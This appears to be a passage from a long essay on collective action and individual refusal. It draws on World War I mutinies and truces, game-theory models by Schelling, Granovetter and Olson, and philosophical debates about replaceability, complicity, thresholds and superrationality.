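Generals disliked the truces because Germany held most of Belgium and part of northern France, and a permanently quiet front would have let it keep that territory. Soldiers could easily evade orders to be more aggressive, since a patrol could avoid the enemy and gunners could fire at nothing. Raids were much harder to fake because headquarters could count the prisoners and casualties afterwards. In each raid, ten to two hundred men entered the enemy's trench to kill or capture people. The men in the raided trench wanted revenge and could no longer predict when the next attack would come. Axelrod argues that regular raids destroyed the truces in this way, although the soldiers on both sides would have preferred to keep them.

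### The French army refuses to attack

In April 1917 the French commander, Robert Nivelle, promised a breakthrough within two days. His offensive on the ridge called the Chemin des Dames caused well over 100,000 casualties and failed to break through. Over the next two months soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions mutinied. Most estimates of their number lie between 25,000 and 40,000. Some wanted peace at once, and many more wanted leave, better food and an end to hopeless attacks.

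Few of the mutineers went over to the enemy or abandoned the front. Typically a unit resting behind the lines refused to go back up for an attack, and many told their officers they would still defend the trenches. They were citizens of a country under invasion and did not want Germany to win. Leonard Smith, in *Between Mutiny and Obedience* (1994), a study of one French division, argues that the men were in effect negotiating with their commanders over which risks were reasonable.

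Philippe Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May, gave the mutineers some of what they wanted. He improved leave and food, and for the rest of the year he replaced large offensives with limited attacks supported by heavy artillery. Military courts passed more than five hundred death sentences, but the army carried out only about fifty, and some later historians put the number nearer thirty.

The mutineers refused in a way that did not leave France undefended. If the Germans had attacked, they would probably have met defended trenches, although nobody can be sure how well the worst affected divisions would have fought. The French were also lucky that the Germans learned little about the mutinies until the unrest was nearly over. France's allies bore some of the risk too. The British commander, Douglas Haig, later said he had attacked in Flanders that summer partly to take pressure off the French,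 though historians doubt this was his main reason.

### The Russian army goes home

Many Russian soldiers took a similar position after the revolution of March 1917 overthrew the Tsar. They would defend the line but not die for new territory. The new government nevertheless ordered an offensive in July. It gained ground for a few days. Then units began to refuse orders to advance, and a German counterattack drove the army back. Allan Wildman's *The End of the Russian Imperial Army* describes how soldiers' committees increasingly decided which orders to obey. In November the Bolsheviks seized power, promising peace and land, and peasant soldiers went home in enormous numbers. The two sides agreed to an armistice in December.

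At the peace talks in Brest-Litovsk, Germany demanded large territories that its army already occupied. On 10 February 1918 Leon Trotsky, who led the Russian delegation, announced that Russia was leaving the war and sending its army home, but would not sign the treaty. He hoped that German workers would not let their government attack a country that had stopped fighting. Hundreds of thousands of them had gone on strike in Berlin and other cities two weeks earlier, but the authorities had broken the strike.

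When the Germans advanced on 18 February, they met almost no resistance and covered more than 200 kilometres in the first week. General Max Hoffmann called it the most comical war he had ever known, because his men put a few infantrymen with machine guns on a train, captured the next station and moved on. This was about as close as the war came to one side refusing to fight, and it did not stop the other side from attacking.

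Germany's new terms were harsher than those Trotsky had refused to sign, and Russia accepted them on 3 March. John Wheeler-Bennett, in *Brest-Litovsk: The Forgotten Peace* (1938), calculated that Russia gave up about a third of its population, a third of its farmland and nearly nine tenths of its coal mines. Many of the people in those lands were Poles, Finns or Lithuanians who had no wish to belong to Russia, so the loss of territory did not always harm them. Russia's departure also hurt its former allies, because Germany moved dozens of divisions to the west, where it attacked the British and French on 21 March.

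### The pacifist reply

A pacifist can accept all of this and still argue that refusal should be compared with continuing the war. Brest-Litovsk was a bad peace, but nearly two million Russian soldiers had already died in the war, and hardly anyone died in the advance of February 1918. Lenin argued for signing on roughly these grounds, since Russia had no army left and could only lose more by waiting. The treaty lasted eight months. International Viewpoint's *100 years ago* puts the deaths in the whole war at about 10 million soldiers and 7 million civilians, and it is hard to name anything the governments of 1914 demanded of each other that was worth that many lives.

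Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914 offer a rough comparison. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August, and its government protested but did not resist. Two days later they invaded Belgium, which fought. John Horne and Alan Kramer, in *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), found that the invaders deliberately killed about 5,500 Belgian civilians in the first months, largely because they imagined that civilians were shooting at them. Luxembourg went hungry under occupation but suffered nothing like this, and both countries were independent again after the war. However, Germany wanted little from Luxembourg except its railways, and Luxembourg regained its independence because other countries had fought; if France had also let the German army through, nobody would have been left to force it out.

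In "War and Non-Resistance" (1915), Bertrand Russell imagined that Britain disbanded its forces after a generation of training in passive resistance, and that Germany then invaded. The Germans would need British officials, policemen and workers to run the country. If all of them refused, the invaders could shoot some but would get very little out of the rest. A government would also find it harder to persuade its own people that they needed protection from a country without an army. Unilateral disarmament would remove one side of the security dilemma, because nobody could mistake it for preparation to attack.

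Passive resistance works best against an invader who needs the inhabitants' work, and is much weaker against one who wants the land without them, as Nazi Germany did in much of eastern Europe. Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that nonviolent defence relies on the invader's observing some limits and fails against one who is willing to kill or deport the resisters. The philosopher David Rodin questions armed defence in *War and Self-Defense* (2002), asking what justifies killing invaders who would shed no blood unless someone resisted them. If they threaten only a country's independence, it isn't obvious that independence is worth thousands of deaths. But a country that gives way to every such threat may soon receive another, as the Russians discovered when the terms grew worse within two weeks.

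Germany tried passive resistance soon afterwards. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its main coal region, to collect unpaid reparations. Miners, railwaymen and officials refused to work for them, with the German government's backing. The occupiers expelled well over 100,000 people and killed roughly 130, far fewer than would have died in a war, and for months they got much less coal than they wanted. But the German government had to support the strikers financially, and it printed money to do so, which helped destroy the currency. The government called off the resistance in September. The troops left in 1925, after Britain and the United States had helped arrange a new reparations settlement.

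## How can we tell whether people need enforcement or only assurance in order to leave?

The Ruhr's strikers needed their government's money for as long as they stayed out. The French and German socialists of 1914 had hoped only for a believable promise that workers across the border would strike too. A promise is enough for people who would gladly leave if the others did, but people who would do even better by staying behind after the others had gone need a lasting reward or punishment. It is hard to tell the two kinds of people apart from outside, since both go on competing and complain about it.

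### Hockey helmets

In September 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Ted Green, an ice hockey player for the Boston Bruins. Few professional players in North America wore helmets then, and *Newsweek* reported why. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with this report. Bobby Hull, Chicago's star, blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared that opponents would laugh at them. One said he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't," though he admitted this was foolish, and added that nobody would mind if the league made them all do it. Green's teammate Don Awrey was so shaken that he promised to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that Boston television viewers knew he still played without one.

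These reasons for not wearing a helmet put players in different games. If a helmet narrows a player's view, he has an advantage without one whatever the others wear, so the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. But ridicule shrinks as more players wear helmets, so a player who fears only ridicule is in an assurance game and needs to know that enough others will join him.

A rule can also change what people think of a player who wears a helmet. Schelling notes that nobody thinks a baseball batter timid for wearing the helmet his league requires, but a hockey player who chose to wear one might look frightened. He also mentions boys who would never have rented a dinner jacket for the school dance but liked being forced to wear one. An order from the hockey league would therefore have helped even players who feared no penalty for disobeying it.

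According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players left to themselves never wear helmets, yet almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots. "Never" is too strong, because most National Hockey League players already wore helmets when the league made them compulsory in 1979. That would be surprising if players had always had a stronger incentive to go without, although incentives had probably changed too, because younger players had grown up with helmets in junior hockey. The rule exempted men who were already professionals, and a few of them never wore one. The last, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. So players in the same league did not all have the same incentives.

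### A hundred shopkeepers

Schelling's method is to work out how much each choice is worth to a person, depending on how many others make it. Imagine 100 shopkeepers who all open on Sundays and would all like the day off. For any one of them, let *k* be the number of the other 99 who have left the Sunday trade. Leaving is worth *k*, because a closed shop loses less business when fewer of its rivals are open. In the first town, shoppers will go to any shop that is open, so staying is worth *k* + 20. In the second town, shoppers don't much like walking down a street that is mostly shut, so staying is worth only *k*/2 + 20.

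| Others who have left (*k*) | Leaving pays | Staying pays, first town | Staying pays, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| 99 | 99 | 119 | 69.5 |

In the first town, staying always pays a shopkeeper 20 more than leaving, so everyone stays and gets 20, although they would get 99 each if they all left. A shopkeeper who leaves loses 20 and adds 1 to the payoff of each of the other 99. The town as a whole gains 79, but no shopkeeper has a reason to leave.

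If all the shopkeepers sign an agreement to close, anyone who breaks it gets 119 instead of 99. This will still be true a year later, even if every shopkeeper trusts the others completely. A fine of 21 for opening would keep the shops shut, but the town could never safely repeal it. Without the fine, the shops would reopen one after another, each gaining 20 and costing every other shop 1, until each shopkeeper was again getting only 20.

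In the second town, leaving pays better than staying when *k* is greater than 20 + *k*/2, that is, when more than 40 others have left. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria. If nobody has left, each shopkeeper gets 20 and would get 0 by leaving alone. If everybody has left, each gets 99 and would get only 69.5 by reopening alone. To move from the first equilibrium to the second, the shopkeepers need a credible plan to close on the same day. If a shopkeeper expects the others to act together, he does better by closing when he thinks the chance that they will close is above about 40%. The town could also impose the fine of 21 for a few months and then repeal it, because by then nobody would want to reopen.

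Schelling separates collective problems in which the better outcome lasts once people expect it from those in which it needs coercion, an enforceable contract or some way of making each person's choice depend on everyone else's. He treats the prisoner's dilemma as one of many situations that need enforcement. He also warns that outsiders may not want the problem solved, since the people trying to discipline each other could be racketeers keeping a code of silence.

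A group can gain by leaving even if most people stay. If 30 shopkeepers in either town close together, they get 29 each instead of 20, and a group needs at least 22 members to gain anything. The shops that stay open get more, 50 each in the first town and 35 in the second, and any member of the group would gain by reopening. So a group of 30 needs enforcement even in the second town. A group of 42 there does not, because each member would lose by reopening while the other 41 stay closed, and the shops still open would gain by closing too. An organiser in the second town might have to hold the first few dozen together by contract or loyalty, but could end the contract once 42 had closed.

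The number of competitors can also determine which game they are in. If the second town had only 35 shops, *k* could never be more than 34, and staying would always be each shop's best choice, even though all 35 would be better off leaving together. Schelling concludes that some prisoner's dilemmas are really assurance games with too few people to get past the threshold.

### People with different thresholds

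The shopkeepers in the second town all have a threshold of 41. Real shopkeepers would differ. A devout one might close whatever the others did, and one with large debts might close only if nearly everyone else had. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much these differences matter. His main example is a riot. The police are less likely to catch any one person in a large riot, so people who would never start one may join when enough others have.

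Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person breaks a window and nobody joins. Although the two crowds differ by only one person, newspapers would report the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

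If these were thresholds for closing on Sundays, the second crowd would be a town with 99 open shops. Paying one of the two shopkeepers with a threshold of 2 to close for a few weeks would lead the other to close, and then the rest would follow one by one. Before that happened, a visitor would naturally think that the shopkeepers liked Sunday trading.

Chance can have the same effect as that small change. Granovetter supposes that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99% is equally common. In about half of them, at most one person riots, because either nobody has a threshold of 0 or nobody has a threshold of 1. He also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. As he gradually increased the spread, the number of rioters rose to about six and then jumped to nearly 100.

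Granovetter's warning against guessing people's wishes from what a crowd does is convincing. The model is harder to use for prediction, because nobody can usually measure thresholds precisely enough beforehand, and one can explain almost any outcome afterwards by choosing thresholds to fit it. Granovetter gives a threshold of 100% to people who would not join under any circumstances. Everyone in the first town has this threshold, since leaving never pays however many rivals have gone, so one shop closing there would not lead others to close.

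Sometimes two different groups have to move at once. Sellers advertise on Craigslist because buyers look there, and buyers look there because that is where the sellers are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, calls this a two-factor market. If all the sellers moved to a rival site that would be better for everyone, but the buyers didn't follow, the sellers would soon come back. Craigslist solved this problem by first gathering buyers and sellers in one city, San Francisco, but a newcomer would have to attract people who already have a site that works. Yudkowsky thinks scientific journals keep their position in a similar way. Universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so scientists send those journals their best work, and the journals stay prestigious. In both cases, nobody would have to police the new arrangement once everyone had moved, which is why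 he finds such failures more frustrating than prisoner's dilemmas.

### Is it harder for larger groups?

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually fail to act in their common interest unless they can force their members to contribute or offer them something private in return. Suppose someone spends $20 on work worth $100 to the group, which shares the benefit equally. In a group of four he gets $25 back, so he gains even if nobody else helps, but in a group of 100 he gets back only $1. Large groups also find it harder to organise and to notice who isn't contributing. Olson thought this explained why trade unions tried to make membership compulsory, and why American farmers' organisations sold their members insurance.

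This calculation assumes that a larger group spreads the same benefit more thinly, which isn't always true. Schelling compares shipowners who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to limit their catch. The lighthouse depends on how many owners join. If 20 can afford it between them, it is still worth building when 80 others use it without paying. Limiting the catch depends on how many whalers stay outside the agreement, because 20 who hold back achieve nothing if enough others hunt without limit, and the whales they spare are left for the others to kill.

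A larger group may also be more likely to contain the few people willing to start. The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell made this argument against Olson in 1988, and Granovetter's model supports it. If each crowd that gathers has a 10% chance of becoming a riot, a town with one crowd will probably stay quiet, but a city with ten has a 65% chance of at least one riot.

### When everyone wants the same thing

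Olson's free riders gain by leaving the work to others. Large groups can also fail when nobody has anything to gain by cheating, as Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). They put students at Texas A&M University in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose a number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, without talking to the others. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times his or her own number.

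If everyone chose 7, they each earned $1.30, the most anyone could get. If everyone chose 1, they each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Nobody could earn more by choosing a lower number when everyone else chose 7, so this was an assurance game, and the students could see which outcome was best.

Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991) reports that the students' first choices varied widely. After each round they learned the group's lowest number, and they soon began to choose lower numbers. Within ten rounds, 72% were choosing 1. The experimenters then made effort free, so that a high number carried no risk. Immediately, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students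 evidently understood the game and had just seen each other choose 7, but this didn't give them enough confidence to keep choosing it when it was risky.

A calculation shows why. When the others will choose only 7 or 1, a student does better to choose 7 than 1 if there is more than a 50% chance that they will all choose 7. With one partner, he needs to be just over 50% sure of that partner. With 14 others who choose independently, he needs to be more than 95% sure of each of them, because a single 1 ruins the result for everyone.

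The same students also played in pairs. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. So a small group alone did not solve the problem, and it mattered that students could build trust with a particular person.

Few real competitions are as fragile as this. In the second town, a person is better off leaving as long as 41 others leave, whatever the other 58 do. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also ran a version in which pay depended on the group's middle number instead of its lowest, usually with nine players. Crawford reports that these groups did not sink to 1. They nearly always settled on the middle number from the first round, even though they would all have earned more at 7. A group that can tolerate a few doubters may therefore still stay where it happened to start.

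In later experiments, the economist Roberto Weber showed in 2006 that some groups could keep up high effort if they began as pairs and slowly added members who had seen how the earlier rounds went.

### A contest that gets harder to quit

A shopkeeper who hesitates for a month can still leave on the same terms, but in some contests waiting makes it more expensive to leave. The economist Martin Shubik described one in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay his bid. Suppose one person has bid 95 cents and another $1. The first will lose 95 cents if he quits, but only 5 cents if he bids $1.05 and wins. So he raises his bid, and the other bidder, who now stands to lose a dollar, has the same reason to go on.

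Each new bid adds only ten cents to what a bidder has already offered and might win him the dollar, so it seems worth making if he thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the other bidder will give up. But if neither gives up, both can keep making this reasonable calculation until each has lost far more than a dollar.

*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes Shubik's report that the two payments often totaled between three and five dollars. He advised playing at a party with a large crowd in high spirits, so this is weaker evidence about how people behave in cabinets or boardrooms.

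O'Neill (1986) argues in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* that bidders who thought ahead would do much better. If two people have $2.50 each and bid in steps of five cents, someone who has already bid $1.55 would rather add his last 95 cents and win than quit without the dollar. His opponent can foresee this and should give up once faced with a bid of $1.55. Someone who has bid 60 cents would likewise add 95 cents to reach $1.55, so the first bidder should open at 60 cents and the other should let him have the dollar. This works only if each knows how much the other can spend and expects him to reason in the same way.

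Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, studied the original game, without adding features to prevent escalation. They found no equilibrium in which the auctioneer collects more than a dollar on average. If Shubik's guests regularly paid three dollars or more, they were either making mistakes or bidding for something besides the money, such as not being the one who backed down.

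Unlike a shopkeeper in either town, one bidder can end the contest by quitting unilaterally. But the one who quits takes a loss while the other gets the dollar, so each waits for the other to quit. They could agree to stop and share the dollar, but the agreement would need enforcement, because whichever bidder is behind could break it and win with one more bid.

### Finding out which game it is

While every shop is open, the two towns look the same. Everyone gets 20, and the first to close would get 0. The towns differ only once some shops have closed, and they differ most when all but one have. A shopkeeper can therefore tell which town he lives in by asking himself whether he would stay open if all the others had closed.

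His private answer is more reliable than any promise he makes to the others, for the same reason that the spearmen's promises to stand were unreliable. Past behaviour is harder to fake. If a power cut once closed most of the shops on a Sunday, we could check whether the few that opened had their best day of the year or hardly any customers.

Some people may answer yes and others no, as the hockey players did, but those who answer no may still be able to leave. In the second town, even if as many as 58 shopkeepers refused ever to close, the other 42 would still do better to stay shut. In the first town everybody would answer yes, and any agreement would have to bind them all or allow some free riders.

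It also matters whether people can see who is cheating. Everyone at a hockey match can see who isn't wearing a helmet, but people can't see a concealed gun. Schelling considers people who would rather go unarmed if the others did. If they can't tell how many others are armed, they don't know whether enough have disarmed to make it safe to put their own weapons away. Reliable searches could then help even if nobody had the power to ban weapons, because people would learn how many others were armed. Inspection may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to act against the cheats it finds.

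Finally, a prisoner's dilemma may not need an outside enforcer if the same people keep playing it, as the soldiers in the quiet trenches did. Suppose the shopkeepers in the first town agree to close on Sundays, and if anyone breaks the agreement, they will all open every Sunday from then on. A shopkeeper who cheats gets 119 once and 20 a week afterwards, instead of 99 a week, and so loses on average by cheating if the chance of another Sunday is always above about one fifth.

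That condition is even easier to meet than the one for the trench truces, but a hundred shopkeepers would find it harder to rely on. A truce involved two units, and each knew who had fired. If one shop opens, the threat requires the other 99 shopkeepers to give up their own Sundays to punish it, and the cheat may doubt that they will. Mistakes are also more common in a large group. If each shopkeeper had a 1% chance of opening by accident each Sunday, all 100 would stay closed on only about 37% of Sundays. The shopkeepers would do better to punish only the one who opened, perhaps by expelling him from their association, but then they would have to agree on who does the expelling and make sure he does it.

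## Is there any point in refusing alone?

A shopkeeper in the first town who closes alone loses 20 and gives each of the other 99 shops 1, so his sacrifice does some good even if nobody follows him. Many people who think of refusing cannot count on doing even that much good. Draft boards like the one that called up Gene Keyes had quotas to fill, and another young man probably went in his place. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a person refused. Where it is high, a person who refuses can lose years of freedom without changing anything for anyone else.

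### The job someone else will take

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams describes a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will push the research forward faster.

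Williams meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. Utilitarianism seems to require George to take the job. Suppose he would advance the research by 5 units a year and his rival would advance it by 8. If George refuses, the weapons arrive sooner and his children are worse off, so on utilitarian reasoning his hatred of the weapons is itself a reason to take the job.

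The argument depends, though, on how likely the laboratory is to find a rival and where he would come from. If it has only a 50% chance of filling the post without George, his refusal leaves it with an expected 4 units of research a year instead of 5. Refusing slows the laboratory's expected research if the chance of a replacement is below 62.5%. And if the rival would leave another weapons laboratory that couldn't replace him, George's refusal takes one chemist out of weapons research even though his own post is filled.

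In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. He thought it very hard to dispute if we judge acts by their consequences. According to Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover accepted the conclusion where an act really makes no difference, but thought people were too quick to assume that theirs didn't. A donation to famine relief, for example, will not end the famine but may save a life.

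Glover also imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a plate of 100 baked beans for lunch. A bandit who takes a whole plate has robbed somebody of lunch. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, no villager notices any single bandit's theft, but every plate ends up empty. Glover concludes that each bandit still does a hundredth of the harm. This is a good answer to a polluter who says his own smoke is too thin to matter. It doesn't settle George's case, because a bandit who stays at home saves the villagers nothing if another bandit comes in his place.

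A refusal can also affect what other people do later. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence help create "a climate where social pressures are less." In Granovetter's crowd of 100, the first person to act eventually brings in everyone else. But other people have to find out about the refusal. Keyes burned his draft card in front of reporters, whereas George would be turning down a job in a private conversation.

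### Keeping out of it

Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) sets out Williams's two replies to the utilitarian. One is that utilitarianism makes us responsible for too much, because it treats what we let others do as if we had done it ourselves. If George refuses and his rival develops a deadlier gas, the utilitarian counts this against George.

The other reply concerns integrity. George has built his life partly around his opposition to chemical weapons, and he can't simply weigh it against a salary. Yet the utilitarian expects him to set it aside whenever someone worse would take the job, and holds that George's duty to make the weapons grows stronger the keener that other person is.

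Glover called this argument the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that lies might even rule the world, but not with his help. A utilitarian can object that other people bear the consequences of George's integrity. If his rival would finish the research a few months sooner and nobody would ever use the gas, most of us would probably let George refuse. If finishing sooner would lead to thousands of deaths, his commitments would seem a poor reason for allowing them. People with terrible commitments can also have integrity, including a chemist who has devoted his life to making the gas. So Williams makes a better case that George may refuse than that he must.

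Another reason for George to refuse is that he would otherwise be complicit, sharing in a wrong that others commit. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives the example of someone who joins a group assault and violates the victim's rights, even if the victim would have suffered the same injuries without him. Likewise, if George helps to design a gas, he is one of the people who made it, however many others could have taken his place.

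Some philosophers instead explain complicity as support that benefits wrongdoers. Budolfson points out that this explanation fails when one person's contribution has no effect on the wrongdoer. The explanation would also clear George completely, since the laboratory would be better off with his rival. The comparison with the assault seems closer to what troubles him.

### One chance in a thousand

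The arguments from integrity and complicity do not depend on George's refusal reducing the number of weapons. But when many people share the work, there is an argument that one person's refusal can be expected to do some good.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. Suppose the butcher orders 25 more chickens for every 25 he sells. Most purchases then change nothing. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens he will sell that day has a 1 in 25 chance of bringing the day's total to an exact multiple of 25. In that case, she would have spared 25 birds by not buying hers. On average, then, buying one chicken causes one more to be raised and killed, just as it would if the butcher replaced each bird separately.

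The same reasoning applies to refusal. Suppose that 1,000 people work at a plant making a gas that will kill 2,000 people, and that the plant will have to close if at least 500 of them refuse to work. One worker's refusal makes the difference only if exactly 499 of the other 999 refuse. If he thinks that every number of other refusers from 0 to 999 is equally likely, his chance of being decisive is 1 in 1,000, and he can expect to save two lives by refusing. That equals his share if the 2,000 lives were divided equally among the 1,000 workers.

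This also changes the case for joining the mutiny of 100,000 soldiers. Joining would do almost nothing for a mutineer's own safety, but peace would save the 20,000 soldiers who would otherwise die. With a one in 100,000 chance of bringing peace about, one more mutineer would save 0.2 lives on average, while raising his own chance of dying by 0.005. He would have reason to join as long as he valued each comrade's life at more than a fortieth of his own.

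The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, made a similar argument for voting. By one estimate, a voter had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The United States then had about 230 million people, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was more than twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory. A utilitarian who ignored such chances because they were tiny would leave out most of what mattered.

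### When hardly anyone else will refuse

Kagan accepts that his argument fails if the shopper has special information. If a reliable caller tells her that 66 other people will buy chickens that day, she knows that hers would be the 67th and that the butcher will order two crates of 25 whether or not she buys it.

Budolfson argues that we often have enough information to know that we are nowhere near a threshold. He imagines a man called Richard who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour have the rest for a small payment. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. One sale could therefore lead to 5,000 extra shirts. But a given customer's purchase has that effect only if Richard's sales that month total exactly 18,001. A customer who knows his sales history will put the chance of that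 far below 1 in 5,000, so her purchase has almost no expected effect on how many shirts he prints.

A gas worker's chance of being decisive also depends on what the workers know about each other. The table shows what one worker can expect from refusing, given his beliefs about the other 999. In the rows with a percentage, he assumes each of the others decides independently.

| His belief about the others | Chance that exactly 499 refuse | Expected lives saved |
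|---|---|---|
| Every number is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Each has a 50% chance of refusing | about 1 in 40 | about 50 |
| Each has a 45% chance of refusing | about 1 in 5,400 | about 0.4 |
| Each has a 5% chance of refusing | less than 1 in 10³⁶¹ | effectively none |

If each worker has a 5% chance of refusing, he expects about 50 refusals, and the number will hardly ever reach 80. The chance of exactly 499 refusals is so small that no benefit could make up for it. Refusing is most valuable when about half the workers are already expected to refuse, and much less valuable for the person who has to go first.

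The last row assumes that he knows the 5% figure exactly and that nothing could change many workers' minds at once. Real people should be less certain. Suppose he is 99% sure of the 5% figure but thinks there is a 1% chance that some scandal has made every number of refusals equally likely. His chance of being decisive is then 1 in 100,000, and he can expect to save 0.02 lives. That is a hundredth of a full share, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance of a scandal.

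Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, thinks Budolfson exaggerates how much we usually know. Unsold meat can go to dog food manufacturers, for example, so farmers may not notice small changes in demand. But this only moves the thresholds further apart, so a purchase that crosses one affects more animals. Even experts don't know where those thresholds are in the worldwide chicken trade. Low profits this year can also discourage people from starting farms next year. Hedden therefore thinks Kagan's conclusion largely holds for chickens, but he agrees that it can fail in an election where voters know from polls that one candidate is far ahead.

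A conscript's position usually seems closer to the lopsided election. He may not know how many refusals would stop the war, but he can often see that there have been far too few. His best hope of affecting the war is then to influence other people, which the calculation in the table leaves out.

### If the others reason alike

The table treats the other workers' choices as independent of this one's. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his magazine columns, argues that this is a mistake if they are all reasoning about the same problem in the same way. In 1983 he tested the idea on 20 friends by post.

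Each friend was to send back one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, as a move in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other 19. Scientific American would pay two players $3 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would therefore get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. The friends could not consult each other and would play only once, and Hofstadter told them to aim only to make as much money as possible for themselves.

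Hofstadter compares the dilemma to dividing 507 by 13. Two children on opposite sides of the country will both get 39 if they divide correctly, although neither influences the other. Likewise, he argues, if the dilemma has one rational answer, all rational players will reach it. They will either all cooperate and get $57 each or all defect and get $19 each, so they should cooperate. He calls people superrational if they reason this way and rely on each other to do so.

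Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Axelrod, who explained the trench truces by repetition, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over it and wanted to cooperate, but defected because his choice couldn't affect anyone else's. One cooperator flipped a coin, and another didn't want an international magazine to report that he had defected.

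Hofstadter was disappointed, but Nagel had a point. We can agree that all rational players will give the same answer and still think the answer is D. The children can't make 507 divided by 13 equal 49 by noticing that they would both prefer 49. Whether the players may choose between "all C" and "all D" depends on what makes a choice rational, which is what's in dispute.

Philosophers have two main theories about this. According to causal decision theory, people should choose the act that would cause the best results, which means defecting. According to evidential decision theory, they should choose the act that gives them the best evidence of good results. If the other player usually chooses as I do, my cooperating is evidence that he has cooperated too.

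How likely the players must be to choose alike before cooperating is better depends on the payoffs. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* discusses a version by the philosopher David Lewis in which two players get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A player who defects alone gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Under evidential decision theory, a player should cooperate if the chance *c* that they choose alike is above 50.05%. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is worth 3*c* and defecting is worth *c* + 5(1 − *c*), so cooperating is better only if *c* is above five sevenths, or about 71%. Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random had a 56% chance of having made the same choice.

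*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* applies the same reasoning to voting. A voter in a safe state has almost no chance of deciding an election, but similar people in swing states may be weighing the same considerations. If she votes, she has some reason to think that they will too. Likewise, a gas worker who decides to refuse could conclude that more than 5% of his colleagues will too.

But an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. The same paper acknowledges that evidential decision theory gives strange advice to an undecided voter who has always happened to pick the loser. She should vote for the worse candidate, because her vote would be evidence that the better one will win. Also, if the worker already knows how his colleagues think, he may learn little more about them from his own decision.

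### Two thousand postcards

Hofstadter also tried his idea on a much larger group. In June 1983 he announced a "Luring Lottery" with a prize of $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. Anyone could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number of entries on a single postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 readers would think seriously about it. The best plan for them all was to each roll the equivalent of a die with 6,667 faces and enter once only if a particular face came up. He would then probably have received one or two cards, and the average prize would have been nearly $520,000.

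More than 2,000 people wrote in. Of the 1,133 who asked for a single entry, many congratulated themselves on cooperating, although their group's entries alone would have cut the prize to about $883. Another 33 people asked for a million entries each, and fourteen asked for a googolplex, which is 1 followed by more zeros than anyone could write out. Some readers defined numbers so large that Hofstadter couldn't tell which was the largest, and the prize was effectively zero.

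If his guess of 10,000 was about right, most of the serious readers sent nothing, perhaps out of restraint or because they forgot. It made no difference, because one person entering a googolplex was enough to ruin the lottery for everyone.

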